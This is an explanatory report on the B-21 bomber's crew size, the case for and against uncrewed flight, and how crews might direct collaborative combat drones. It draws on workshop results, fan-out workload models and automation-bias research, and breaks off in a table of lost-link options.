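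The announcement refers to "extended-duration" missions in contested environments but doesn't otherwise explain what the analysis behind it found. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) suggests rest, redundancy and the workload of refuelling and attack runs as reasons, which are plausible but are the magazine's own explanation. The aircraft's price may be another reason. Davis said in January that the B-2 got two pilots partly because the aircraft was so expensive and the Air Force was buying so few. The B-21 is cheaper and the fleet will be larger, but the U.S. Air Force fact sheet gives an average procurement cost of $692 million per aircraft in 2022 dollars, so a second pilot costs little compared with losing one.

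### Did the one-pilot proposal reveal advanced AI?

The War Zone (TWZ) inferred from the one-pilot proposal that the B-21 would have advanced AI, since a lone pilot would need help. The requirement for uncrewed flight supports that inference because it gave Northrop Grumman a reason to develop such software from the start. The technology is also credible, as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded automated co-pilots since the early 2010s, and some commercial aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency.

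This is partly right. The B-21 is presumably less demanding to fly than older bombers, since a general who knew the classified design was willing to give up a pilot. Trimble's *Weapon Specialist Could Replace One Pilot In B-21 Cockpit*, the Aviation Week article that made the memo public, also connects the debate with "increasing cockpit automation". But automation includes much more than AI. An autopilot that holds a course, manages fuel and wakes the pilot when something fails would make one-pilot cruising safer without having any of the tactical judgment that "virtual co-pilot" suggests.

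The proposal also has explanations that don't involve software. Bussiere's stated reason was that the mission needed a specialist in sensors and weapons, and the cockpit has only two seats. The Air Force was also 2,000 pilots short at the time (Exchange Monitor, 2025), and a one-pilot crew would halve the pilots needed per bomber. The published quotations from the memo don't mention the shortage, so it is only a possible motive.

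The B-2 has flown with two pilots for decades, so a crew of two doesn't require anything newer than the B-2's systems. Yet when the Air Force finally chose two pilots for the B-21, Air Data News concluded that advanced automation had made that crew possible, comparing it with the larger crew of the B-1B. If a preference for one pilot over two was evidence of advanced AI in the cockpit, then the final choice of two is evidence against it. That evidence should be weak, because fatigue and the price of the aircraft are reason enough to want a second pilot even with excellent software.

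So the debate over the crew is weak evidence of what the B-21's software can or cannot do. Officials have not said whether either test aircraft has tried an uncrewed mode, and they have not ruled out a return to one pilot, as Trevithick observes.

### What an empty cockpit would gain

The most obvious reason to fly without a crew is that nobody can be killed or captured. Retired Lt. Gen. Christopher Miller, a former Air Force planning chief, didn't think this was enough. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*, he points out that the service has always asked pilots to face danger. He would be persuaded by a mission that the bomber could not do with people aboard, such as supporting ground troops for longer than a crew could stay awake.

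Miller's reply doesn't address the risk to rescuers. If a bomber goes down, the Air Force may send helicopters, escorts and tankers to find the crew in airspace where the enemy has just shot down one of the hardest aircraft to detect. The War Zone argues that even reaching the places a penetrating bomber can reach is becoming a serious problem for rescue planners. An uncrewed bomber would need no such rescue. This seems a stronger argument for uncrewed flight than the risk to the two pilots alone, because a rescue could endanger many more people and might still fail.

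Endurance matters less for bombing than for watching and waiting. Crews have already flown to Iran and back, and a bomber that has dropped its weapons has little reason to stay. Supporters of an uncrewed bomber have imagined it circling for days until a hidden target appears, or staying high over a battle to relay data between other stealth aircraft. In those roles, a crew would limit how long the bomber could fly, provided that tankers could keep refuelling it.

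Gates and others also expected an uncrewed bomber to be simpler to design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Obama Bomber* (2010). An optionally crewed aircraft gets almost none of that benefit because it still needs a cockpit, ejection seats and life support, as well as the software and testing for uncrewed flight. When the Air Force considered an uncrewed partner for the B-21, it similarly found that leaving people out of a large aircraft saved little.

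### What it would risk

An enemy could capture an uncrewed bomber and learn its secrets. In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, which appeared largely intact. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that they had jammed its radio link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the cause remains in dispute. Iran later displayed its own drones that closely resembled the RQ-170.

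If the engineer was right, the drone accepted a false position, much as a bomber's navigation filter might after a long gap between fixes. A pilot could have looked out of the window and seen that it was the wrong airfield. If the American account is right, a pilot might have dealt with the fault, or at least kept the aircraft from coming down intact. But a crew can't always keep an aircraft's secrets from being captured. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft with 24 people aboard made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after a collision, and the crew destroyed only some of the secret material before China took custody of the aircraft.

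A lost B-21 would also be expensive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Gates once said losing a single B-2 could be "a national disaster akin to the sinking of a capital ship", because there were only 20. Losing one B-21 from a fleet of 100 would remove 1% of the force instead of 5%, which makes the risk easier to accept. But a larger fleet does nothing to protect the technology, since an enemy needs only one aircraft to study.

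Then there are the links, which an enemy can jam. Even with a working link, Air & Space Forces Magazine argued in 2010, sensors would give a remote pilot a poorer sense of the situation than a crew has. Full autonomy would remove the need for a link, but the magazine thought it was far off and that the human brain was "cheaper and better". That judgment has aged, now that software flies prototype combat jets. What remains is the trouble nobody planned for, such as two navigation sources that disagree near a border, or damage that no one simulated. A crew can turn back on its own judgment when the mission no longer makes sense. Software without a link can do so only in circumstances that its designers or planners foresaw well enough to prepare it for. The objection is sharper still for nuclear missions, and Lt. Gen. Dave Deptula, asked about a pilotless nuclear bomber, said: "We could do it,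 [but] why would you?" (Air & Space Forces Magazine carried the remark.)

Most of these objections are much weaker for ferry flights, which move an aircraft between bases without a mission. Over friendly territory the links should work, no enemy would be shooting at the aircraft, and Americans would recover the wreckage after a crash. Uncrewed ferry flights would also spare crews some tiring work. They are probably the easiest place for the Air Force to start if it ever takes up the option, and The War Zone has sensibly suggested having pilots aboard to test each function before the aircraft flies without them. But uncrewed ferry flights would provide little of the main benefits of an empty cockpit, because ferry crews don't face enemy fire or need rescue behind enemy lines.

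## What could uncrewed aircraft do for a bomber, and can they keep up?

The Air Force could also keep people in the bomber and give the most exposed jobs to uncrewed aircraft flying near it. A bomber on its own has to find its targets, get past the radars that guard them and survive any fighters that come after it. Some of this work involves transmitting, which can reveal a stealth aircraft's position. But a B-21 may start its mission in South Dakota, and the uncrewed aircraft the Air Force is buying can't fly nearly far enough to accompany it from there.

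### The jobs on offer

A scout drone would fly ahead, search with its own radar and pass on what it found, so the bomber would not have to transmit. A jammer would mask a radar's echoes with noise. A decoy would reflect radar much as the bomber does, giving the defenders a false track. Other drones could wait for a radar to switch on and then attack it, or carry extra missiles for the bomber's targets. An escort would carry air-to-air missiles to fight off interceptors.

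Some of these jobs work against stealth. A scout that only listens reveals little, but a jammer alerts the defenders that an attack is coming, even if they can't see where. Planners would probably want to jam late, or in several places at once, including some with no bomber nearby.

### The 2022 workshop

The fullest public attempt to work out which uncrewed aircraft a penetrating bomber needs is a workshop that the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, held on 26–28 July 2022, according to Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief*. *The Next Frontier* (Lee and Gunzinger, 2022) describes how more than 40 operators, engineers and scientists from the military and industry planned bomber strikes in a war over Taiwan, using the aircraft they expected the United States to have in 2030. In the scenario, China opens with missile salvos against Taiwan and American air bases.

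The participants split into three teams:

- The ship team had to destroy the main warships of a Chinese naval group 150 nautical miles northeast of the Taiwan Strait.
- The launcher team had to halve the firing capacity of ballistic missile units at two garrisons in southeast China, which meant finding more than 60 mobile launchers. It asked for 16 stealth bombers.
- The airbase team had to shut down a bomber base in central China for at least 72 hours. It asked for ten B-21s, half of them just to deal with air defences.

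The three teams each planned a strike without new drones first, and all lacked ways to track moving targets and protect the bombers. They expected China to attack satellites and communications early, so the bombers would have to search with their own sensors and sometimes transmit. The two teams attacking the mainland thought the risk so high that a commander might not approve the mission.

Each team could then invent up to three types of drone. Lee and Gunzinger's slides and a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine give the results:

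| Team | Job | Number | Price each | Gross weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Defence against aircraft | 40 | $60.7 million | 72,769 lb |
| Ships | Scouting and radio relay | 10 | $4.2 million | Unclear |
| Ships | Carrying two anti-ship missiles | 20 | $16.4 million | 33,688 lb |
| Launchers | Escort, attacking air defences | 10 | $60.7 million | 51,231 lb |
| Launchers | Search and attack, launched from stealth bombers | 144 | $1.7 million | 2,769 lb |
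| Launchers | Search and attack, launched by rocket from B-52s | 120 | $11 million, possibly per rocket | 50 lb |
| Airbase | Escort | 8 | $28.2 million | 16,500 lb |
| Airbase | Attacking air defences | 16, later 32 | $29 million | 27,000 lb |
| Airbase | Jamming | 8 | $8.9 million | 7,000 lb |

The teams mostly wanted many modest aircraft, each doing one or two jobs, because losing one would matter less and the defenders would have more to shoot at. The airbase team gave its drones a radar signature like the B-21's, so defenders couldn't tell which target mattered. RAND analyst David Ochmanek described the effect on a missile crew: "Your scopes are flooded with things that you have to kill." The launcher team's small drones would find the launchers and relay their positions, so the bombers could keep their own radars off. Drones that attacked air defences would also free some of the airbase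 team's B-21s for other targets.

On the last day, the organisers imposed a tighter budget. The airbase team removed the radar from half of its air-defence attackers and doubled their number, and still rated the risk well below its initial level.

Even "modest" drones can be large and expensive. At the listed prices, the airbase team's original 32 drones would cost about $760 million, a little more than one B-21. The ship team's 70 would cost $2.8 billion, or about four B-21s. The ship team's largest drone was a stealthy 33-tonne jet with a fighter's radar, about as heavy as a fully loaded F-35. The prices are also based on an optimistic figure of about $1,000 per pound of empty weight, plus extra for sensors and stealth. Existing military aircraft cost $4,000 to $8,000 per pound.

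With the drones, the ship team lowered its risk rating from significant to moderate, and the launcher team from high to moderate. The airbase team lowered its rating only from high to significant, and blamed the bombers' weapons for the remaining risk. Short-range bombs would force the bombers to fly close to the base, while long-range cruise missiles are so large that each bomber could carry only a few. Lee and Gunzinger therefore recommend a new class of weapons with a range of 40 to 150 nautical miles.

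The people who had just designed the drones made these ratings, and nobody tested them in a simulation. The Mitchell Institute is also part of the Air & Space Forces Association, an advocacy group, and Lee and Gunzinger end by recommending a larger Air Force budget. The workshop is better evidence of what experienced planners think a bomber lacks than of how much drones would help. It is fairly convincing on the first point, since three teams with different targets found much the same gaps.

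The teams also wanted a lot of autonomy. Six of the nine designs would coordinate with one another without an operator, and a seventh would work alone. The other two could carry on if they lost both GPS and their link to people. The teams reasoned that a crew directing dozens of drones would have too much to do and would have to transmit. Without coordination, Lee said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft May Still Help Bombers, Experts Say*, a mass of drones is "just a random herd of cats". But the engineers weren't confident that the software would be ready.

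### Meeting the bomber on the way

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, reaches a similar view in *The B-21 Cannot Go It Alone*. He argues that the B-21 has to hide from every direction for decades while China adds satellites and drones to its air defences. If the bomber has to stay farther back, it will need larger and more expensive missiles, which may fly for an hour or more and need fresh target data on the way. Clark would rather send drones to jam, deceive or attack the defences so that the bomber can get close and use cheaper weapons. The drones could also help the bomber tell real targets from the fake launchers and commercial ships that China might use to absorb an attack.

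Clark proposes launching smaller drones from ships, other aircraft or troops on the ground, so that they join the bomber near the target. Drones that flew the whole route would need the bomber's range, speed and stealth to avoid drawing attention to it, and would then cost too much to buy in large numbers. The workshop teams also proposed drones that take off closer to the target, join the bomber and later leave it.

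The bomber and the drones would have difficulty meeting. If a bomber flying at 900 km an hour is ten minutes late, it is still 150 km away, and the drones burn fuel and risk detection while they wait. If both have lost GPS and are avoiding transmissions, navigation errors of a few kilometres make it harder for them to find each other. Clark concedes that the communication networks and planning software for such teams did not exist when the B-21 first flew in late 2023.

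### The aircraft the Air Force is buying

The Air Force is building its first CCAs for fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and the type stopped flying for about six weeks until its software was fixed.

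On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both types into production and dropped the prototype "Y" from their designations. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The price is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that Col. Helfrich said it meets or beats the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. That figure is about what the airbase team's escort would cost and half the price of the other teams' escorts.

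Tests have since moved from single aircraft to groups. By September, FQ-42As were flying alongside crewed fighters, though Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that real teaming trials were still to come. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time.

Shield AI announced on 10 November that its Hivemind software had flown collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft too far away to see. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls the flight a first. It took place on 26 October, with two FQ-44As over a Nevada test range (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). In December, four CCAs are taking part in the largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF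 Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

The workshop's engineers worried most about coordination between drones in 2022, so the October flight is real progress. But it involved two aircraft over a friendly test range, and coordinating several dozen over China would be much harder.

### Software sold separately

The Air Force also based the June contracts on the division between flight autonomy and mission autonomy. General Atomics and Anduril supply the airframes, while six companies, including those two, can compete over six years to supply the mission software. The Air Force calls this arrangement "software sold separately". It explains in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI won the first round of funding, and that it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

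The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned standards, makes this possible. It defines how mission software connects to an aircraft, so that a program from any of the six companies should run on any CCA that follows the standards. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) reports that the three companies flew their programs aboard the two prototype types early in 2026.

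The standards make frequent updates easier and let the Air Force replace a disappointing software company without replacing the fleet. It will pay the full licence fee only if the people using the software find it good enough. Switching still takes work. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes how engineers from Anduril and Shield AI ran many simulations and hardware tests before Hivemind could work with the YFQ-44A's flight controls.

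This arrangement could help a future bomber escort, because a longer-range airframe could start with software already flown on CCAs. The escort would still need new tactics. As Lee and Gunzinger point out, autonomous aircraft of the kind they studied can only carry out missions their developers have trained them for, and so far those developers have been training them to work with fighters.

### The range problem

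Range should be a bigger problem than speed. The CCAs are jets, and the B-21 will presumably fly below the speed of sound, as the B-2 does. In May 2025 Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, published a chart that gave both CCA types a combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles. Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out to do its job and still get home. The Taiwan Strait is about 6,000 nautical miles from Ellsworth, the B-21's first base, so a CCA with a 700-nautical-mile radius could cover about an eighth of the bomber's round trip.

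Basing the CCAs nearer the target is the simplest remedy, and it may be enough for a strike at sea, since Okinawa is about 400 nautical miles from the Taiwan Strait. But the airbase team put the shortest distance from southern Japan to its targets at about 1,500 nautical miles. That is slightly more than twice the published minimum radius, so a CCA with only that radius could not reach them even on a one-way flight.

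Forward bases are also within range of Chinese missiles. The workshop teams wanted to spread their drones among roads and short civilian runways, which would make them harder to hit but also harder to supply. A later Mitchell Institute exercise on CCAs found the same problem and listed personnel, fuel and airlift among the aircraft's needs. Forward basing also gives up an advantage of the B-21, which Austin said at its unveiling "won't need to be based in theater", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Northrop Grumman Unveils B-21 Raider, Intended for Manned-Unmanned Teaming*. If the bomber's escort needs a base there, the mission depends on a host government's permission and on a runway that China can attack.

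CCAs could cross the Pacific if they were able to refuel in flight, but they would need to do so often. An aircraft that refuelled every 1,000 nautical miles would need five refuellings to reach the Strait from Ellsworth, so ten aircraft would need 50 one way. The last stretch would be worse because tankers are large and easy to find, which is why the workshop's planners rejected refuelling for fighter escorts. If tankers stayed 1,000 miles (870 nautical miles) off the Chinese coast, a CCA with a radius of 700 nautical miles would have to turn back before reaching land.

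A larger drone could carry more fuel. The standard equation for a jet's cruising range shows why this gets expensive:

range = (speed / fuel rate) × (lift / drag) × ln(starting weight / final weight)

An uncrewed escort that could go everywhere with a bomber would have to be much like a bomber itself, because of the fuel it would need. For example, a small jet might fly at 450 knots with a lift-to-drag ratio of 12 and burn 0.8 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust. To fly 1,400 nautical miles, fuel would have to make up 19% of its starting weight. To fly 12,000 without refuelling, the share would be 83%, which leaves too little for the structure, engine, sensors and weapons. An efficient flying wing that burned 0.6 pounds and had a ratio of 20 would need 55% for the longer distance. It would also have to be big, because a radar and missiles weigh the same however far they travel.

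The uncrewed partner that Kendall dropped in 2022 would have had a range similar to the B-21's, at a target price of about half the bomber's, or about $346 million. That would buy eleven CCAs at $30 million each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operational Imperative No. 6* (2023) notes that Kendall's decision still left room for drones that help the bomber through the outer defences without going deep into enemy territory. The workshop teams were free to ask for an escort with the B-21's range, but none did, and most of their designs could fly a few thousand miles.

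An intermediate size therefore seems the most promising for escorts. The Air Force has not published firm requirements for its next group of CCAs. According to Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, the company, which also builds the B-21, has flown Talon Blue, a candidate for later orders. The shared manufacturer isn't evidence that the two aircraft will fly together.

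The remaining option is for another aircraft to carry the drones most of the way. This suits small scouts, jammers and decoys, especially expendable ones. But a drone inside a bomber takes space from its weapons, and the launcher team seems to have been optimistic about how many would fit. It wanted 24 on each stealth bomber, which at the listed weight would total about 66,000 pounds, more than the two 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrators that a B-2 can carry. Launching from a B-52 outside the defences avoids that problem, but the drones then need enough range to reach the target area themselves. An escort with a fighter's radar and several air-to-air missiles would be too large for a bomber's weapons bay.

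### What the Air Force says about pairing them

In January 2026, The War Zone asked Gen. Davis whether B-21s would control CCAs. The Air Force is building CCAs mainly for fighters, starting with the F-47, a crewed stealth fighter still in development, and Davis called that "the first step". He said using them with bombers was "certainly possible in the future", and that the B-21 would be a more logical partner than the B-52. But he said their range would limit their use on missions from the United States, because they "don't quite have the extended flight envelopes" of the bombers. Their published radius is about 700 nautical miles, far less than a bomber's.

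Davis also said the B-21 would fly with the F-47 "under certain circumstances". If the F-47 brings its own CCAs, uncrewed aircraft could protect a bomber whose crew doesn't direct them. The fighter would still need the range to accompany the bomber, and Allvin's chart lists its combat radius as only a little more than 1,000 nautical miles.

The bomber could also do some of its own fighting. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Confirms Bombers Could Have A Major Air-To-Air Combat Role*, reported on 22 October that the Air Force is exploring air-to-air capabilities for its bombers alongside its plans for more fighters and CCAs. A bomber has room for many missiles and can carry them farther than any CCA can. But each missile would take space from bombs, and firing one could reveal the bomber's position. A drone scouting ahead might find the target while the bomber stayed silent and supplied the missile,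 so this role could increase the need for scouts and reduce the need for escorts.

As of early December 2026, the Air Force has not announced that it has fielded CCAs with any bomber. The CCAs are still in testing, and the Air Force hopes to have the first in operational service towards the end of the decade.

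## How much control does a crew have over its uncrewed aircraft?

In early October 2026, an F-22 fighter and an uncrewed YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base and met in the air. According to Anduril's account in 曾 (2026), *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, the F-22's pilot then sent the drone updated mission plans over a tactical data link, a radio network that carries data between military aircraft. This was the first time a pilot had directed one of the Air Force's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) from the cockpit of another aircraft.

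The YFQ-44A follows a mission plan and handles its own flight controls, throttle and landing. Anduril didn't design it for remote piloting, and after its first flight a spokesperson told Janes that nobody was working a stick and throttle behind the scenes. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October the F-22 pilot gave the aircraft "high-level directives", which its software interpreted and carried out in real time.

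The Air Force has not published the orders, but a similar test that General Atomics announced in February gives a fair idea of them. An F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for CCAs, to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). For a patrol, the pilot picks the area, and the software has to work out the turns, speeds and spacing.

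October's test was narrow. The pilot directed "a single YFQ-44A", according to an Air Force release quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), and the drone only simulated its combat tasks. Public accounts mention no jamming, broken link or order misread by the software, and they give no measure of the pilot's workload. The test is good evidence that a pilot can send a drone an order in flight and the drone will carry it out. A bomber crew would also need to know how many drones it could direct, and what they would do when the crew was too busy to answer or didn't want to transmit.

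### What the Air Force reserves for people

The U.S. Air Force is firmest about human control of weapons. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". A human operator decides whether to release a weapon and keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

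In the same announcement, Gen. White said such tests show that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This fits the promise well if the pilot chooses one hostile aircraft and orders the shot, leaving the software to turn towards it and launch at the right moment. It fits much less well if the parameters are an area on the map, a type of target and a twenty-minute window. A person still makes the decision, but before anyone knows what will fly into that area. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is relevant to how large the area may be.

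Officials have said far less about decisions that don't involve releasing a weapon. They have not explained who would decide when a scout turns on its radar, when a jammer starts, or when an escort leaves the bomber to chase a fighter. Any of these actions could reveal the bomber, so its crew may care nearly as much about an escort's transmissions as about the escort's missiles.

### How many aircraft can one person direct?

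In supervisory control, a person sets goals and steps in when something goes wrong, while software does the rest. The person's attention is the scarce resource. People can work on only one hard problem at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle. The usual estimate is

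aircraft per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard. If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can attend to four others while it flies alone, and so can manage five in all.

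This assumes that every drone gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

aircraft per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Fifteen seconds of waiting lowers the number of drones one operator can direct from 5 to 120/45 + 1, or about 3.7, which means at most three whole drones. If the operator takes a minute to notice each problem, the number falls to 2.3. Cummings and Mitchell intend even the figure corrected for waiting as an upper limit.

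A pilot who directs drones must also fly the bomber, which limits how many drones the pilot can handle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone takes up 30 seconds in every 150, or 20% of one person's time, so a 70% ceiling allows three drones. If flying the bomber uses 40% of the pilot's time, the 30% left under that ceiling is enough for one. A B-21 crew could direct more drones if one pilot flew while the other directed them, but only if both pilots were awake and the second had no other work, such as managing the bomber's sensors and weapons.

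More autonomy raises the number of drones one person can direct by lengthening the neglect time, which is how long a drone can operate without attention. The launcher team at the Mitchell Institute's 2022 workshop wanted 274 drones and 16 stealth bombers, or about 17 drones per bomber. If one person directed 17 drones, spending 30 seconds on each and keeping none waiting, each drone would have to operate on its own for eight minutes between turns. At 900 km an hour, it would fly 120 km in that time.

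The Air Force hasn't said how many CCAs it expects one pilot to direct. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter, as Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

The number of drones a pilot can direct also depends on trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can operate alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a study that compared its model with the two most common ones, both older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The example above shows why. A pilot who doesn't trust a drone for the full 120 seconds, and checks it after 60, can direct three drones instead of five. A pilot who trusts it for 240 seconds leaves it without needed help for two minutes.

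Pilots can only learn how far to trust a drone by flying with it. At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft for service, expects the lessons about trust to be as valuable as the technical ones, such as whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works.

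### What happened when people tried it

Cummings and Mitchell drew their waiting times from a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones took off with routes and targets already assigned. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when threats appeared or moved, and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%.

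The main cause was a loss of situation awareness, meaning that operators lost track of events and didn't realise that a drone needed them. In the most automated version, the software acted unless the operator objected, which should have removed most of the queue. The predicted number of drones an operator could control still fell by 36%, because operators had to notice a problem before they could object. A 36% cut would reduce the textbook estimate of five drones to three, and a 67% cut would reduce it to one.

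People have poorer situation awareness when they have too much to do or are bored. A bomber crew could experience both on one flight, with many hours over an ocean followed by a busy half-hour near the target.

Some evidence favours software that asks for approval before acting. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, twelve people directed one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The software's advice was always right for some of them and wrong 5% of the time for others. Software that proposed an action and waited for consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and software that acted unless someone objected. So requiring human approval doesn't have to reduce performance, at least when the operator directs no more than four drones and isn't also flying an aircraft.

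Flight tests come closer to real conditions but have produced few numbers. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, pilots in an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones during air combat training. Hodges, in the Air Force news release *Air force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, says the flight reduced pilot workload but gives no measurements. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics executive who has flown in a jet with a tablet for controlling drones, found it "really hard to fly the airplane" and also think about the drone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. His account deserves more weight than the news release because it goes against his company's interest in selling drones.

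The Air Force's acquisition office seems to agree. Its military deputy, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected, Trevithick reported.

### When approving a proposal is real control

Cropsey proposes making lethal decisions "largely intuitive" for the pilot, much as a phone hides complex electronics behind a simple screen. A simple screen would save time, but it could also hide the evidence a pilot needs to disagree with the machine, and people already tend to agree with machines.

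Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Airline pilots made both kinds of error in a simulator study by some of the same researchers. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it.

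On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew approved the shot, but they were in a poor position to do anything else. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. They had little outside information because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

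A B-21 pilot asked to approve an escort's attack on an approaching fighter could end up in much the same position. A fighter at 1,800 km an hour and a bomber at 900, flying towards each other, close 90 km in two minutes. If four escorts each need a decision and each decision takes 30 seconds, the pilot needs the full two minutes to make them all. Under that pressure, the pilot would be tempted to approve all four at once.

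The pilot also needs to know why the software classified the approaching aircraft as hostile. A red symbol on a map shows only the classification. To question it, the pilot would want to see which sensor detected the aircraft, how long ago, and what else the aircraft might be. Sending those details takes more data than sending a symbol, which adds radio traffic.

The pilot must be able to refuse a drone's request to fire without making things worse. This depends partly on what the drone does after a refusal. If it flies home, the pilot may approve a doubtful shot just to keep the escort. The crew should lose no more than that one shot by refusing, and pilots should know before take-off what the drone will do if their answer is late or never comes.

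The Air Force could test whether requiring pilots' approval gives them control by including bad proposals in training flights and counting how many the pilots reject. If pilots approve bad proposals about as often as good ones, the requirement adds delay but very little control.

### A bomber that has to stay quiet

A stealth bomber tries to keep its presence secret, and every order it transmits to its uncrewed escorts gives the enemy a chance to find it. A fighter pilot can send escorts a stream of orders if the enemy already knows the fighter is there.

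Communicating with drones exposes a bomber mainly when it transmits. It can receive without transmitting, so a scout drone could send it a steady picture of the area ahead and expose only itself. But the crew has to transmit to approve a drone's action, so it could know a great deal about what its escorts were doing and still be reluctant to correct them.

An enemy outside a narrow radio beam has trouble detecting it, and F-35s already use such beams to exchange data with each other. But the sender must know where to point the beam. At 50 km, a beam three degrees wide is about 2.6 km across. If satellite navigation has failed and the bomber's estimate of the drone's position is 5 km off to one side, the beam misses. The bomber would then have to search for the drone or use a wider beam, and either would make the bomber easier to detect.

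The crew can also transmit less. The Air Force often calls the controlling pilot a "quarterback", after the American football player who starts a rehearsed play by calling out a short code. Escorts could likewise take off with several complete plans aboard, and the bomber could select one with a burst lasting a fraction of a second. This would avoid most transmissions but would limit the crew to situations that the planners had foreseen.

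The remaining option is to give the drones more authority in advance. Holding formation and avoiding collisions are easy to hand over, since a crew would never want to manage them by radio. Letting a scout drone turn on its radar is riskier, and letting an escort drone fire is riskier still. A sensible division might be for the crew to break radio silence only to authorize each shot. But an escort will most often need to fire when enemy fighters are near, which is the worst time for the bomber to transmit.

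Someone outside the bomber could give the approval, such as the pilot of an F-47 in the same operation or a controller far behind the front. The bomber could then avoid transmitting, but its protection would depend on a longer communications link that the enemy could jam.

The Air Force has promised that an operator keeps command and control "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with a bomber mission under radio silence. On such a mission, either the operator is somewhere other than the bomber, or "control" includes orders given an hour earlier. The Air Force made the promise about a programme built for fighters, and it may not yet have had to decide which of these it means for bombers.

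### When the link is gone

Designers normally give a drone instructions to follow if it loses contact. It may return to base, loiter (circle and wait), continue its task, or abort (give up the task at once and come down at a preset place).

| Choice | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Over friendly territory or open ocean | The bomber loses its escort, and the drone's path may lead an enemy to a base |
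| Loiter | When the gap is likely to be short | The drone burns fuel and makes an easy target while the bomber flies on |
| Continue | For a decoy or jammer already near its target | The crew can't cancel an order that has become a mistake |
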